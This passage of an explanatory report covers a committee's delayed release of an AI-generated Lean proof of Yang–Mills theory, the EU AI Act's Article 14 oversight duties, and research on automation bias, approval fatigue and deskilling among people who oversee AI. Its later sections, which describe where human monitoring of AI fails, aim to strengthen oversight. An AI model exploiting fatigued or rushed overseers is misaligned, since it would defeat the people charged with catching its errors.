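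| 10 November | The committee declared itself satisfied | The Lean code and the committee's assessment |
| 25 November | The committee released everything else it held | All the material, including the written proof |

The committee concentrated on whether the definitions and the statement of the theorem matched the standard ones, which Lean can't check. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* on 3 November that they were checking this. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they were satisfied a week later, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

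Their best argument for holding the proof back is that the check found two problems. First, OpenAI's original formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A commenter on the physics blog of Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, had warned in October that someone could prove a theory exists and discover later that it was a complicated description of particles that never interact. The committee wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's proof passed. Second, OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work on which the proof relies. Douglas and colleagues concluded that a group like theirs should hold such material for a short, fixed period and then release it with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. They noted that the preprint server arXiv already holds papers for a few days while moderators look at them.

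Mathematicians objected almost immediately. Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) reports that AGMAI called for the details to be released at once. It also questions the choice of reviewers, as Woit thought only one of the five, Arthur Jaffe, was an expert in rigorous constructions of this kind. A commenter on Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* rejected the comparison with arXiv, because its moderators don't publish the title and summary of an extraordinary paper while withholding the paper. For a month, people could repeat OpenAI's claim, but outsiders couldn't challenge the argument behind it.

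This objection is convincing, but it counts against the early announcement more than against the check. If OpenAI had stayed silent until the committee finished, the public would have learned of the claim and its limits together. The committee also had little reason to keep the written proof secret after 10 November. Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* reports that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into their own written proofs.

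On 25 November the committee gave way and said it would release whatever it received until physicists had settled a policy on delays in an open discussion. It still thought a brief hold was right, but said that a group that delays results shouldn't also set the policy on delays. It marked the remaining material as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew about.

Experts still disagree about what the proof achieved. Woit says that the official description of the prize problem requires a proof to show that ever finer approximations have some limit and to establish enough about that limit. He thinks OpenAI's proof does only the first. In an Economist article that Mint republished, Edward Witten, who wrote that description with Jaffe and is also a member of AGMAI, called the proof a "very important milestone", though he expects a proof of the mass gap to be far off. Both could be right,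 because a proof can be an important advance without meeting the prize's terms.

Woit was harsher about the newly released material on other theories, and after a quick look he thought one part was probably worthless. He reasoned from base rates. A Lean proof of something new and important shows that a paper contains something worth finding, but he had seen thousands of physics papers make grand claims that came to nothing. That is a sensible reason not to spend a month on another, but the same reasoning would also lead an expert to dismiss the rare good paper.

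### Formalising too much too quickly

Avigad and colleagues like the goal of translating all of mathematics into Lean, which can settle whether a new proof is valid, but they warn against rushing to do it with AI. They write that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all".

Their reason is that few people doubt the established theorems, so a Lean version is valuable mainly if others can use it. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results about packing spheres in higher dimensions, which another team was already working on. The team found that the company's code wasn't worth the effort of cleaning up, so they discarded it and wrote a better version, still with plenty of help from AI. Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in only 11 days, but Avigad and colleagues think the resulting 13 million lines of code probably have little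 lasting use.

Avigad and colleagues accept that the case is different for a new result such as the Navier–Stokes proof, where the Lean code gave people a reason to believe something they couldn't read. But a careful library also makes new results easier to evaluate, as Mathlib did with the Riemann proof. If AI fills a library with definitions that nobody has examined, every later theorem that uses them will need the slow check that Mathlib made unnecessary. They also fear that a grand failure would discourage good research and be hard to recover from. This is a forecast by people who have spent years building such libraries by hand, and some of their closest colleagues oppose large-scale formalisation with AI altogether.

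### What European law asks of human overseers

A hospital has to act on an AI's output the same day and can't spend months deciding how to review it, as mathematicians can with a proof. The European Union's AI Act covers some of these cases. Article 14 requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or form part of certain medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The article doesn't apply to an AI system merely because it proposes a drug for research or proves a theorem.

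Under Article 14, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

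The rule on automation bias calls for awareness, which may not be enough, because people can know that a machine may be wrong without knowing where to look for its errors. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers missed most of the silent defects despite a written warning.

### Time, skill and authority

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign people to it, train them and give them time. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. In one of their examples, an AI looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects the report on a particular patient, a senior colleague audits past decisions, and someone else checks over months whether the system's accuracy is declining.

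Of the things reviewers need, time is the easiest to take away. A radiologist who checks 120 scans in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. If the hospital buys an AI so that she can check twice as many, she has two minutes. The problem is worse with AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and produce records faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep getting requests for permission stop paying attention to what they approve.

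Experts can lose their skills because the system usually works. Mitchell and colleagues trace this worry to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less ready she is when it fails. They recommend building pauses into an agent's work, rotating overseers before they tire, and making sure that experts keep practising their own skills. These measures would reduce some of the speed that people use AI for. Mitchell's paper is a position paper and Gaube's is a framework, so neither tests how well such measures work.

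An overseer also needs the power to act on what she notices. The radiologist can overrule one report, but if she sees the same mistake every week, someone has to be able to retrain the system or stop using it. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation can create an illusion of control if it makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving her the means to do so. AGMAI had plenty of expertise but no power to make OpenAI follow its advice, whereas the Yang–Mills committee could withhold a proof that, by its own account, it didn't fully understand.

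A hospital could test whether its overseers have enough time and authority by hiding known errors in their normal workload, at the normal pace, with safeguards to keep the errors from reaching patients. If the overseers miss most of the errors, the hospital could give them more time per scan and repeat the test. More time won't help if they catch the errors but can't get anyone to act on them.
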